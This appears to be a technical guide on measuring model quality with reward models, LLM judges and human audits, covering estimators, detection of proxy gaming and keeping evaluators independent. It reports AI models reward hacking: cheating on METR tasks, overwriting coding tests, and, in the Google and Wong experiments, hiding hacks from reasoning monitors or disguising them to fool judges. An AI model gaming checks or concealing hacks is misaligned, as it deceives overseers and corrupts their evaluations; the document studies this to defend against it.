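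This method works only for tasks with a definite answer and for judges that can find it. On the programming problems, it cut the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23, but widened it for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64. The method would also fail on the chemistry question above, where the judge would probably leave out the same details as the policy.

A stronger judge is a poor anchor for measuring a panel's errors. Afrin and Shihab show that if a team treats one judge's scores as the true quality, every mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all the others. Two anchors with unrelated errors would in principle solve this, because only the panel's real errors appear in both sets of measurements. But when Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as anchors, the models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths and −0.21 on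 open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. A team would do better to combine a judge with an executable test, or with human verdicts where no test exists.

Later outcomes usually arrive too late to help choose a checkpoint, but they can show which verdicts the evaluators agreed on in earlier rounds were wrong. Outcomes can also mislead, since a customer may leave satisfied with a confident wrong answer.

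### Change the style and keep the content

The format test for choosing a judge also works on individual verdicts on which the evaluators agree. If both evaluators prefer B's answer only when it has headers and bullet points, their agreement is weak evidence that its content is better.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into a measurement. For each output, they made five versions with a different format but the same content, and five with altered wording or content but the same format. They then compared how much the judge's score fell on average for each type of change:

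G = drop from changing format / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content)

A high G means the score depends mostly on format. They flagged outputs above a threshold of 0.6, chosen using human-labelled examples. Before using a reformatted version, they checked automatically that it kept the original meaning. False alarms rose from 6.2% to 18.3% when versions failed the check.

The ratio G can exceed 1 when a change raises the score, although the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the score fell by 0.31 when the format changed but rose by 0.12 when the content did, which makes G about 1.6. Recording both score changes along with the ratio is safer.

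Akter and colleagues combined this test with two other detectors and compared the results with human labels on 1,200 pairs of responses. They report that 74.2% of flagged cases were real and that the system caught 78.6% of all real cases, but these are also the figures for the best of their eight combinations of task and judge. Their separate comparison of the detectors gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system, close to the average over the eight combinations.

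The formatting test misses most exploits that survive reformatting, such as invented citations, which are still false in a plain paragraph. On its own, the test caught 76.4% of cases that relied on format but only 18.3% of invented citations, 14.2% of confident fabrications and 11.7% of responses that flattered the user. The detector that tracked how well judge scores matched human ratings caught 67% to 71% of these last three types, but it requires human ratings.

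The team reformats the outputs on which the evaluators agree, has both evaluators score them again, and sends an output to a person if either verdict changes. This requires several extra evaluations per output, but reviewers spend time only when a verdict changes. Outputs whose verdicts stay the same should remain in the pool for the random audit, because people may still find a false claim that reformatting would not expose.

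## Turn the mixed verdicts into one score

After the review, a team has human verdicts on some prompts and only automatic verdicts on the rest. Using the human verdicts where they exist and the automatic ones elsewhere leaves the evaluators' shared errors in the total. These errors bias the total if they favour one side more than the other.

### Finish the invented example

The reward model and the judge disagreed on 300 prompts. On 220 of them, only the reward model chose checkpoint B, and reviewers preferred B on 66 and rejected it on 154. On the other 80, only the judge chose B, and reviewers preferred B on 48. Reviewers therefore agreed with the judge on 202 of the 300 prompts. The 154 rejections fit the suspicion that training taught B to please the reward model.

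B wins 114 of the disputed prompts. If the team accepts every agreed verdict, B's total is 480 + 114 = 594 wins, or 59.4%.

The team also audits 60 of the prompts on which both evaluators chose B and 40 of those on which both chose A, drawn at random. People prefer B on 51 of the 60 and on 4 of the 40. Applying these shares to the whole of each group gives the last column:

| Group | Prompts | Reviewed | People prefer B | Share | Estimated wins for B |
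|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose B | 480 | 60 | 51 | 85% | 408 |
| Both chose A | 220 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 22 |
| Only the reward model chose B | 220 | 220 | 66 | 30% | 66 |
| Only the judge chose B | 80 | 80 | 48 | 60% | 48 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 400 | 169 | | **544** |

The estimate is 54.4%, compared with 70% from the reward model. Accepting the agreed verdicts made the total five points too high, because the audit implies that about 72 of the agreed wins for B were wrong, compared with about 22 for A.

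The judge's own total of 56% was closer to the estimate than the partly corrected 59.4%. The judge made many mistakes, but those in B's favour nearly cancelled out those against B. Reviewing only the conflicts removed more of the mistakes against B, so the remaining mistakes favoured B overall. A partial correction can therefore make a total less accurate even when every correction is right.

Averaging all the human verdicts would also be wrong, because it would give conflicts too much weight. People preferred B on 169 of the 400 prompts they read (42%), but 300 of those prompts (75%) were conflicts, which make up only 30% of the full set.

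### Calculate the margin of error

Reviewers read every conflict, so the sampling error comes entirely from the audit. If a group has N prompts, reviewers read n of them and prefer B on a share p, the variance of the estimated number of wins is

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

The factor (1 − n/N) is the *finite-population correction*. It reduces the variance to account for the prompts people have already read, and reaches zero when they have read the whole group.

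- Both chose B: 480² × 0.875 × 0.1275 / 59 ≈ 436
- Both chose A: 220² × 0.818 × 0.09 / 39 ≈ 91

The variances add up to 527, so the standard error is √527, or about 23 wins. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 45 wins, or 4.5 percentage points. B's share of wins is therefore between about 49.9% and 58.9%. (The method is approximate, particularly for a group with only four preferences for B.)

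The reward model's 70% is far outside this interval. But the interval just includes 50%, so the team can't quite claim that B is better than A. Fifty more reviews could have been enough to support that claim. If the team had audited 100 and 50 agreements instead of 60 and 40, and found the same shares, the interval would have been 51.0% to 57.8%.

The interval describes B's results on these 1,000 prompts. To generalize to new prompts of the same kind, the team also has to account for chance in which prompts it tested. This adds 0.544 × 0.456 / 1,000 to the variance of the estimated share and widens the interval to between 48.9% and 59.9%.

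### Weight each verdict by its chance of review

The same estimate can come from giving each reviewed prompt a weight. An audited prompt from the first group had a 60 in 480 chance of review, so it stands for eight prompts. One from the second group stands for 5.5, and each conflict stands only for itself:

51 × 8 + 4 × 5.5 + 114 × 1 = 544

This is *inverse-probability weighting*. If Yᵢ is the human verdict on case i (1 for B, 0 for A) and πᵢ is the chance that the team's rules would send the case to a person, the estimated share is

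(1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the reviewed cases. The formula works for any review rule that involves chance, as long as the team knows every πᵢ and none is zero. Without an audit, the agreed cases have a πᵢ of zero, and no weight on the conflicts can make up for them. The probabilities are also wrong if reviewers skip long or awkward cases, so the team should track which selected cases never got a verdict.

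A review design that finds many errors may still estimate the total poorly. In the example, the 400 reviews found 215 mistakes by the reward model, while reviewing a random 40% of each group would have found about 118. But the random reviews would have reduced the margin of error from 4.5 points to 2.9. For the most precise total, about 250 of the 400 reviews should have gone to agreements. A team that mainly wants a score can review a random share of the conflicts and use the time saved for a larger audit.

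### Use the judge's scores as supporting data

Weighting uses the evaluators' verdicts only to sort cases into groups. Their scores contain more information, such as how confident the judge was, and a team can use it without treating the scores as correct. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes collecting automatic ratings for every case and human ratings for a sample, then combining them with a *doubly robust* estimator from research on missing data. For an average, it becomes

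estimate = (1/N) × [Σ fᵢ + Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the human verdict predicted from the automatic scores. The first sum adds up the predictions for all N cases, and the second corrects that total using only the reviewed cases.

In the example, if the team uses the judge's verdicts as its predictions, the first total is 560. Reviewers add 66 wins the judge missed and remove 32 it wrongly gave B. The audit removes another 9 × 8 = 72 and adds 4 × 5.5 = 22, so the result is again 544. Starting from the reward model's 700 would also give 544, because neither evaluator's verdict varies within a group. Predictions that vary within a group, for instance with the judge's confidence, would give a slightly different estimate and usually a narrower interval.

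"Doubly robust" means the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the review probabilities are right. The team sets the probabilities itself, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

*Prediction-powered inference* is a close relative for the case where people label a simple random sample. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write it as

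estimate = average judge score on the unlabelled cases + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled cases

With very many unlabelled cases, the estimate's precision depends on how much the difference between human and judge scores varies. A weak evaluator can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. In the example, the human verdicts have a variance of 0.248, but the difference between them and the reward model's verdicts has a variance of 0.272. Mixing this estimate with the plain human average solves the problem, with weights that depend on how closely the human and judge scores correlate. With the best weights, the judge's scores never increase the variance.

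*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version of this idea, if a judge accepts 95% of good outputs, 30% of bad ones and 80% overall, then (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 77% of the outputs are good. If the judge actually accepts 50% of bad outputs, the estimate drops to 67%. Training raised the false-positive rate by more than this 20-percentage-point difference in Zhou's maths experiment, so a team using this method has to measure the judge's error rates on the checkpoint it is reporting.

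### How many human labels to collect

Kim turns the variance of the doubly robust estimator into a sample-size rule. Let n\* be the number of human labels the team would need with no automatic scores, N the number of cases the judge scores, and R² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions. If every case has the same chance of review, the team needs about

n = n\* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n\*/N)

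human labels, which must be a random sample of the N cases. For a target of 200, the formula gives these numbers:

| R² | 400 cases scored | 2,000 cases scored | Minimum, however many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Scoring more cases automatically reduces the number of human labels needed much more with a good judge than with a poor one, but never below n\* × (1 − R²). In the example, R² is about 0.17 for the reward model's verdicts, 0.37 for the judge's and 0.41 for the two together. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, a team with these evaluators would need 59% of the human labels it would need without them.

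R² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the team will collect too few human labels. Suppose a team expects an R² of 0.7, has the judge score 2,000 cases and collects 65 human labels. If the true value is 0.4, the result will be as precise as one from 106 human labels alone, instead of the 200 the team planned for. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of R². Like the calibration set, the pilot should use outputs from the checkpoint under evaluation.

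A judge may be reliable on some kinds of case and not on others. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. It then makes sense for people to review a larger share of the cases the judge predicts badly. With two groups of 500 cases and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design for a target of 200 uses 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second. This total of 94 compares with about 101 if both groups have the same chance of review. In Kim's comparisons, the best split reduced the number of labels by at most 12.9%, so a team has little to gain from perfecting it. A bad split makes a much larger difference, as a team that reviews 150 cases in the first group and 45 in the second needs 195 labels for the same target.

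Kim's method takes human ratings as the standard and doesn't correct for unreliable raters. If reviewers accept polished wrong answers, their mistakes will bias the estimate, and its margin of error won't reflect that bias.

### A limit on what the judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved how much a judge can help when each output is simply right or wrong. With a random sample of human labels and any number of judge verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the two scores as a black box can make the labels worth more than

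1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They also showed that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed.

The limit comes from how rare failures are when the model is good. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and three judges each give the correct verdict on 90 of the answers:

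- The first judge catches all 10 failures and wrongly rejects 10 good answers. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth up to 1.8.
- The second misses five failures and wrongly rejects five good answers. Its ρ² is 0.20, and each label is worth up to 1.25.
- The third accepts everything, so its verdicts add nothing.

All three could report 90% agreement. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. A team that knows nothing else about the judge's errors can rely on its ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points. Even at 99% agreement, the scores must differ by more than two points.

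A judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can even reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge grades true-or-false questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every model is right wherever the judge is right. The models' scores then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as incorrect, so the best model gets the lowest score.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, raising the gain slightly above a factor of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged Llama-3-70B, which was only 5% less accurate. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

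The factor-of-two limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. That can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when the team is evaluating a weak model. The factor-of-two limit may also not apply when comparing two similar checkpoints. In the invented example, the judge agrees with people on about 81% of prompts, while B wins only 54%, so the limit doesn't apply. The general formula still does, and with a ρ² of 0.37 it gives a gain of only 1.6.

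### Score confirmed hacks in more than one way

When human reviewers find that an agent completed a task by cheating, the team has to decide how to count the run, and that choice can change the headline figure more than any sampling error. METR reports a *time horizon* for each model, which is the length of task the model would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's review process, in which language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide the scores.

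In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 as reward hacks. Changing those 14 from successes to failures cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of its interval from 10 hours to 6. The same change would have lowered a simple pass rate by at most 3.6 percentage points. The time horizon fell by more than a quarter because it comes from a curve fitted to success rates at different task lengths, and a few results on long tasks can shift that curve a lot.

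METR had tested the monitor on known hacks by other models, and it caught 95% of them. If it did as well here, it missed about one hack, and that hack would still count as a success.

The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
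|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours in any case.

Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting a hack as a failure assumes that an honest attempt would have failed, and counting it as a success assumes that it would have succeeded. If reviewers have found all the hacks, the model's honest ability lies between the two resulting scores. Discarding the runs assumes that the model cheats as often on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

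The headline score should count hacks as failures, because it measures honest completion. A team testing for dangerous capabilities also needs the higher score that counts hacks as successes, because a model that cheated may have been able to do the task honestly. Rerunning the task with the loophole closed would give better evidence than assuming success or failure.

### What to disclose

A reader should be able to recalculate the score and see how much it depends on the team's choices. A report should include:

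- **The estimate and its interval**, and whether they apply only to the tested prompts or also to new ones.
- **Each evaluator's own total**, with its version and instructions. In the example these are 70% and 56%, next to the estimate of 54.4%.
- **The counts for each group**, as in the table above, including how many cases people reviewed and how the team chose them.
- **The audit results.** Reviewers overturned 9 of 60 agreed verdicts for B and 4 of 40 for A.
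- **Cases without a verdict.** The team can give the score twice, first counting them all for A and then all for B. An audited case with no verdict has to carry its full weight, so one unresolved case among the 60 moves the total by eight wins.
- **The treatment of confirmed hacks**, with the score under the main alternative and the monitor's detection rate on known hacks.
- **Every use of the held-out evaluator's scores**, including any choice of checkpoint or prompt.
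- **The conditions of the human review**, such as the reviewers' expertise, their time limit, whether they saw the automatic verdicts and how often they agreed with one another.
- **Anyone with the power to block publication.** METR's pages on both models state that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR adds that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

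## Repair training without losing the independent check

Once reviewers confirm a hack, the team has to decide how to repair the training that produced it. It can go back to an earlier checkpoint, discard the run and train again, correct the training judge or its rubric, or retrain the reward model on the human verdicts. Each repair changes what the team can learn from the held-out evaluator afterwards.

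| Repair | What happens to the hack | What happens to the held-out evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop earlier | Later habits go, along with later improvements | It chose the checkpoint, so its score for that checkpoint tends to be too high |
| Discard the run | The hack goes, but a new run may find it again | It stays useful if the rejections don't guide the next attempt |
| Correct the training judge or rubric | One loophole closes | It stays held out if the correction doesn't copy its verdicts |
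| Retrain the reward model on human verdicts | Errors found in the conflicts become rarer | Most of the reward model's remaining errors are ones it shares |

Stopping training earlier is the easiest repair. But a hack that is common late in training may already appear in a few answers at the earlier checkpoint, so reviewers should search that checkpoint's answers for it.

Discarding a run that fails a test is safer than training against the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical team whose training ideas produce a bad model 90% of the time, and whose test is right 90% of the time. Of 100 models, 9 of the 10 good ones pass the test, and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones. Half of the models that pass are therefore good, compared with 10% of all models. If the team trained against the test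 instead, bad models could learn to pass it, and passing would then be little evidence that a model is good.

The one-half figure holds however many models the team rejects, but only if each attempt is a fresh draw and some of the ideas are good. If the recipe produces the hack every time, every checkpoint that passes contains it. A test that misses 10% of hacks has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five such checkpoints.

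Correcting the training judge closes the loophole that reviewers found, but the policy may soon find another, as it did in two of Lyu and colleagues' patched runs. To keep the held-out judge independent, the team should write and test the correction on separate cases. *SeekJudge* (2026), for example, tuned the success criteria of a judge for computer-use agents on about 20 human-labelled runs, never on the correct answers to the benchmarks used to evaluate it. Tuning on so few runs could overfit to them, but the benchmarks could still reveal that.

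### Retraining on the conflicts

Retraining the reward model on human verdicts can correct many errors at once, but it can also make the old comparison useless. In the invented example of checkpoints A and B, the reward model was wrong on about 296 of the 1,000 prompts. Reviewers found 202 of these errors among the conflicts, and the audit implied another 94 among the agreements. The judge therefore exposed 68% of the reward model's errors.

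Suppose retraining corrects all 202 errors and changes nothing else. The reward model's accuracy rises from 70% to 91%. However, the judge is also wrong on the 94 prompts the reward model still gets wrong, so it no longer exposes any of the reward model's errors. The correlation between their errors, φ, rises from 0.21 to 0.66.

Real retraining would be less exact, but labels taken mainly from conflicts will tend to have this effect. Adding the audit's verdicts to the training data helps because they include 13 corrections to verdicts the evaluators agreed on. The team should also hold out some human verdicts to test the new reward model, and remeasure how much its errors overlap with the judge's.

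### Send uncertain comparisons to a judge

Some designs bring a second evaluator into training from the start. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model to compare two answers directly. It estimates the difference in reward, p, and an uncertainty, u, which grows as the pair becomes less like the training pairs. Their rule is:

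- if u is at or below a threshold, use p
- if u is above the threshold, use the verdict of a strong judge, DeepSeek-R1

The judge picks one answer or declares a tie. The method treats this verdict as a probability near 1, near 0 or equal to ½, and converts it into a reward difference. The policy writes four answers to each prompt, and training reinforces each answer according to its average reward difference from the other three. The uncertainty u excludes close calls on which people disagree, since a stronger judge may not help with those.

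Xu and colleagues compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. In the two middle rows of the table, the judge receives 42.5% of RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of pairs in RM-Bench, a harder test that includes misleading differences in style.

| Method | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Judge on random pairs | 89.1% | 77.1% |
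| Judge on uncertain pairs | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| Judge on every pair | 92.3% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, grading took 518 seconds with the reward model alone, 3,007 with the judge on uncertain pairs and 5,642 with the judge on every pair. Uncertain pairs took the judge longer than random ones, but sending them still improved accuracy more for the time spent. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs gave 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

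The trained policy improved only slightly. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8% when 18.3% of comparisons were sent to the judge, compared with 28.1% for the reward model alone and 28.5% for random selection. Sending 6.4% of comparisons at random lowered the win rate to 26.5%, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise.

DeepSeek-R1 judged fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, but these were the ones least like the reward model's training data, where a policy is especially likely to find exploits. The policy was therefore optimised against DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek-R1 can't certify the result. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025), a study of search systems, sets an equally strict rule for its own judges. Using one for anything except evaluation afterwards, such as filtering or re-ranking results, counts as training on the test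 set.

### Ask for feedback where the policy and reward model conflict

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, looked for a different kind of conflict. They treated the probability that the policy assigns to an answer as its own opinion of that answer, and compared it with the reward r:

conflict = | (r − mean r) / SD(r) − (log p − mean log p) / SD(log p) |

Here p is the answer's probability, and the means and standard deviations come from eight answers to the same prompt. If an answer's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean reward and its log-probability is 0.5 standard deviations below the mean log-probability, its conflict score is 2. The method selects prompts where the average conflict score is high and the policy and the reward model rank the answers differently. It collects feedback on those answers, retrains the reward model and then trains the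 policy again.

The study calls this human feedback, but no people took part. The labels came either from GPT-4o or from the same reward model that scored the final policies. The GPT-4o runs are better evidence, because the labeller and the final scorer were different models:

| Feedback from GPT-4o | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
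| On random answers | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| On high-conflict answers | −3.53 | 3.31 |

These results favour targeting conflicts over random selection. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues also report that stricter conflict thresholds worked better despite selecting fewer answers. But the matched random samples also improved as they got smaller, with their safety score going from 2.04 to −1.46. The choice of conflicts can't explain that improvement, so part of the benefit of a strict threshold must have another cause.

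The method also misses biases that the policy and the reward model share. If the policy already prefers long answers and the reward model overrates length, the two do not conflict, so nobody labels the answers.

Even if both designs improve the reward, the policy can now exploit the second evaluator's mistakes, as it can when an ensemble serves as the reward. Similarly, if developers retrain the reward model on human verdicts, the policy can learn to exploit whatever those reviewers tend to miss. The final check therefore needs fresh verdicts on new outputs, preferably from reviewers with better tools or more time.

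### What happens to a detector used in training

An accident at Google shows how penalising visible signs of hacking can hide it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features associated with hacking rose by 26% in the solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

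If hacking rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A team that only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to fall. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

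*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) tested penalties on outputs instead of reasoning, with more encouraging results. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with known loopholes. The model could overwrite the tests in a coding task, agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis in a medical chat, or fill a biography with invented facts. A monitor flagged suspected hacks, and flagged outputs lost reward. The monitor was either an LLM judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The researchers ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds.

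In the coding task, a simple penalty failed in most runs. Under the judge's penalty, the policy made its hacks look more legitimate. An explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks and labelled test results appeared in 21%, compared with 5% for each without a monitor. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so no single trick explains the failure.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn, whereas a real monitor makes the same mistake whenever the same trick appears.

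Judges not used in training also became less accurate. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The intervals are wide (12% to 48% for the smallest fall). All the judges used the same prompt, so a judge with different instructions or evidence might have done better.

The penalties worked much better after Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the monitor flagged more outputs, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a more capable judge. Compared with no monitor, hacking fell by 86.2 points in the biography task and by 23.2 points in the medical task, where it matched the level of a model trained without the loophole without hurting performance. The best probe setups removed flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them, which reduced hacking by 22.4 points in the medical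 task but by only 9 in the biography task.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. In the coding task, the model learned to hack in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that training reinforces a trick less when correct answers are common.

These experiments are a good argument for using monitors in training, but the researchers could measure hacking without the monitor because they knew which outputs used the loophole. A team without such labels can't tell from a drop in flags whether hacking has become rarer or better hidden. Even a penalty that reduces hacking can make the detector less reliable. One probe, trained on examples of the exact loophole, suppressed hacking in new runs, but the policy's activations still shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores.

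*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, argues that some of a team's detectors are more useful in training and others are more useful kept out of it. A fast monitor for a common, well-understood hack belongs in training if the team has another way to find that hack.

### How repeated use weakens a held-out score

A held-out evaluator can also lose its independence without entering the reward. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to its training recipe, none of which makes any real difference. Each change moves the held-out score on a fixed set of prompts by a random amount, with a standard deviation of half a point, and the team keeps every change that raises the score. The expected gain is

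20 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 4 points

where 0.40 is the average of a standard normal variable if negative values count as zero. Each decision looks harmless, but the whole gain is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this *adaptive overfitting*, in which repeated evaluation leaks information about a benchmark into decisions about the model.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to limit the damage by counting the information that leaks. Ten pass-or-fail results have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so decisions based on them can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 1,024. If a checkpoint is tested on 1,000 random prompts that played no part in choosing it, the chance that its measured pass rate is off by more than 7 percentage points is at most about 1 in 9,000. If ten pass-or-fail results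 have influenced the choice, that limit rises to about 1 in 9.

This is a worst case, and ordinary decisions usually do less harm, but it shows why a team should reveal as little as it can. An exact score reveals more than a pass or a fail, and a list of failed answers reveals far more than a score.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a *reusable holdout*, which answers many questions while revealing little. Applied to a judge's average score, it would use one set of prompts that developers can study freely and a second set that only a program can read:

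1. The developers ask for a checkpoint's average score, and the program calculates it on both sets.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the program returns the average from the open set. The developers learn only that the two roughly match.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the average from the hidden set with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
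4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The number of questions a team can ask grows exponentially with the number of hidden prompts, provided that few answers reveal overfitting. But the formal guarantee requires more hidden prompts than most teams have. Under the published bound, answering 100 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 55 million hidden prompts, with a budget of ten answers that reveal overfitting. A team with 1,000 prompts can still use the design but can't rely on the guarantee.

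The method also protects only against overfitting to particular prompts. It assumes the hidden prompts are drawn independently from the population of interest and estimates the judge's average score on that population. If the policy has learned to exploit the judge's preference for headers, scores will be equally inflated on both sets of prompts, and the program will report that they match.

### A practical arrangement

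A team can manage these risks by giving three evaluators separate jobs.

| Evaluator | Job | What developers see |
|---|---|---|
| Training evaluator | Supplies rewards, filters data and picks among outputs | Everything |
| Development judge | Tracks checkpoints, finds conflicts and guides repairs | Scores and individual cases |
| Sealed evaluator | Checks the final candidate | Pass or fail, with details only after the decision |

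The sealed evaluator should use different evidence from the other two, since Wong and colleagues' held-out judges lost accuracy together. It could be a hidden test suite or, for open-ended writing, a few hundred careful human verdicts. Before using it, the team should write down what counts as a pass and what it will do after a fail.

An evaluator can move from sealed to development to training, but not back. If the sealed evaluator's detailed results guide a repair, it becomes a development judge and the team needs a new sealed one. The team can add a development judge to the reward once its replacement is ready. Leaving a training evaluator out of the reward for a few months does not make it independent again, because the policy keeps what it learned from it. Later models trained on the policy's outputs can pick up the same behavior, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

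The team can collect a large pool of prompts at the start, divide it at random and keep most of it sealed. It should retire each sealed prompt after use and never test on a prompt whose human verdict helped train the reward model.

A log makes these rules enforceable. Each entry should give the date, the evaluator's version, the prompts and checkpoint, who saw the result and in how much detail, and the decision that followed. The log should also include failed attempts and informal looks, because they can influence decisions as much as a formal test.

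Suppose the team in the invented example retrains its reward model on the reviewers' verdicts and trains a new checkpoint, C. The log would show that the held-out judge compared A with B and then chose the conflicts used for the repair. That judge can still help track C during training. To compare C with B, the team should use an evaluator with no entries in the log, on prompts outside the original 1,000.
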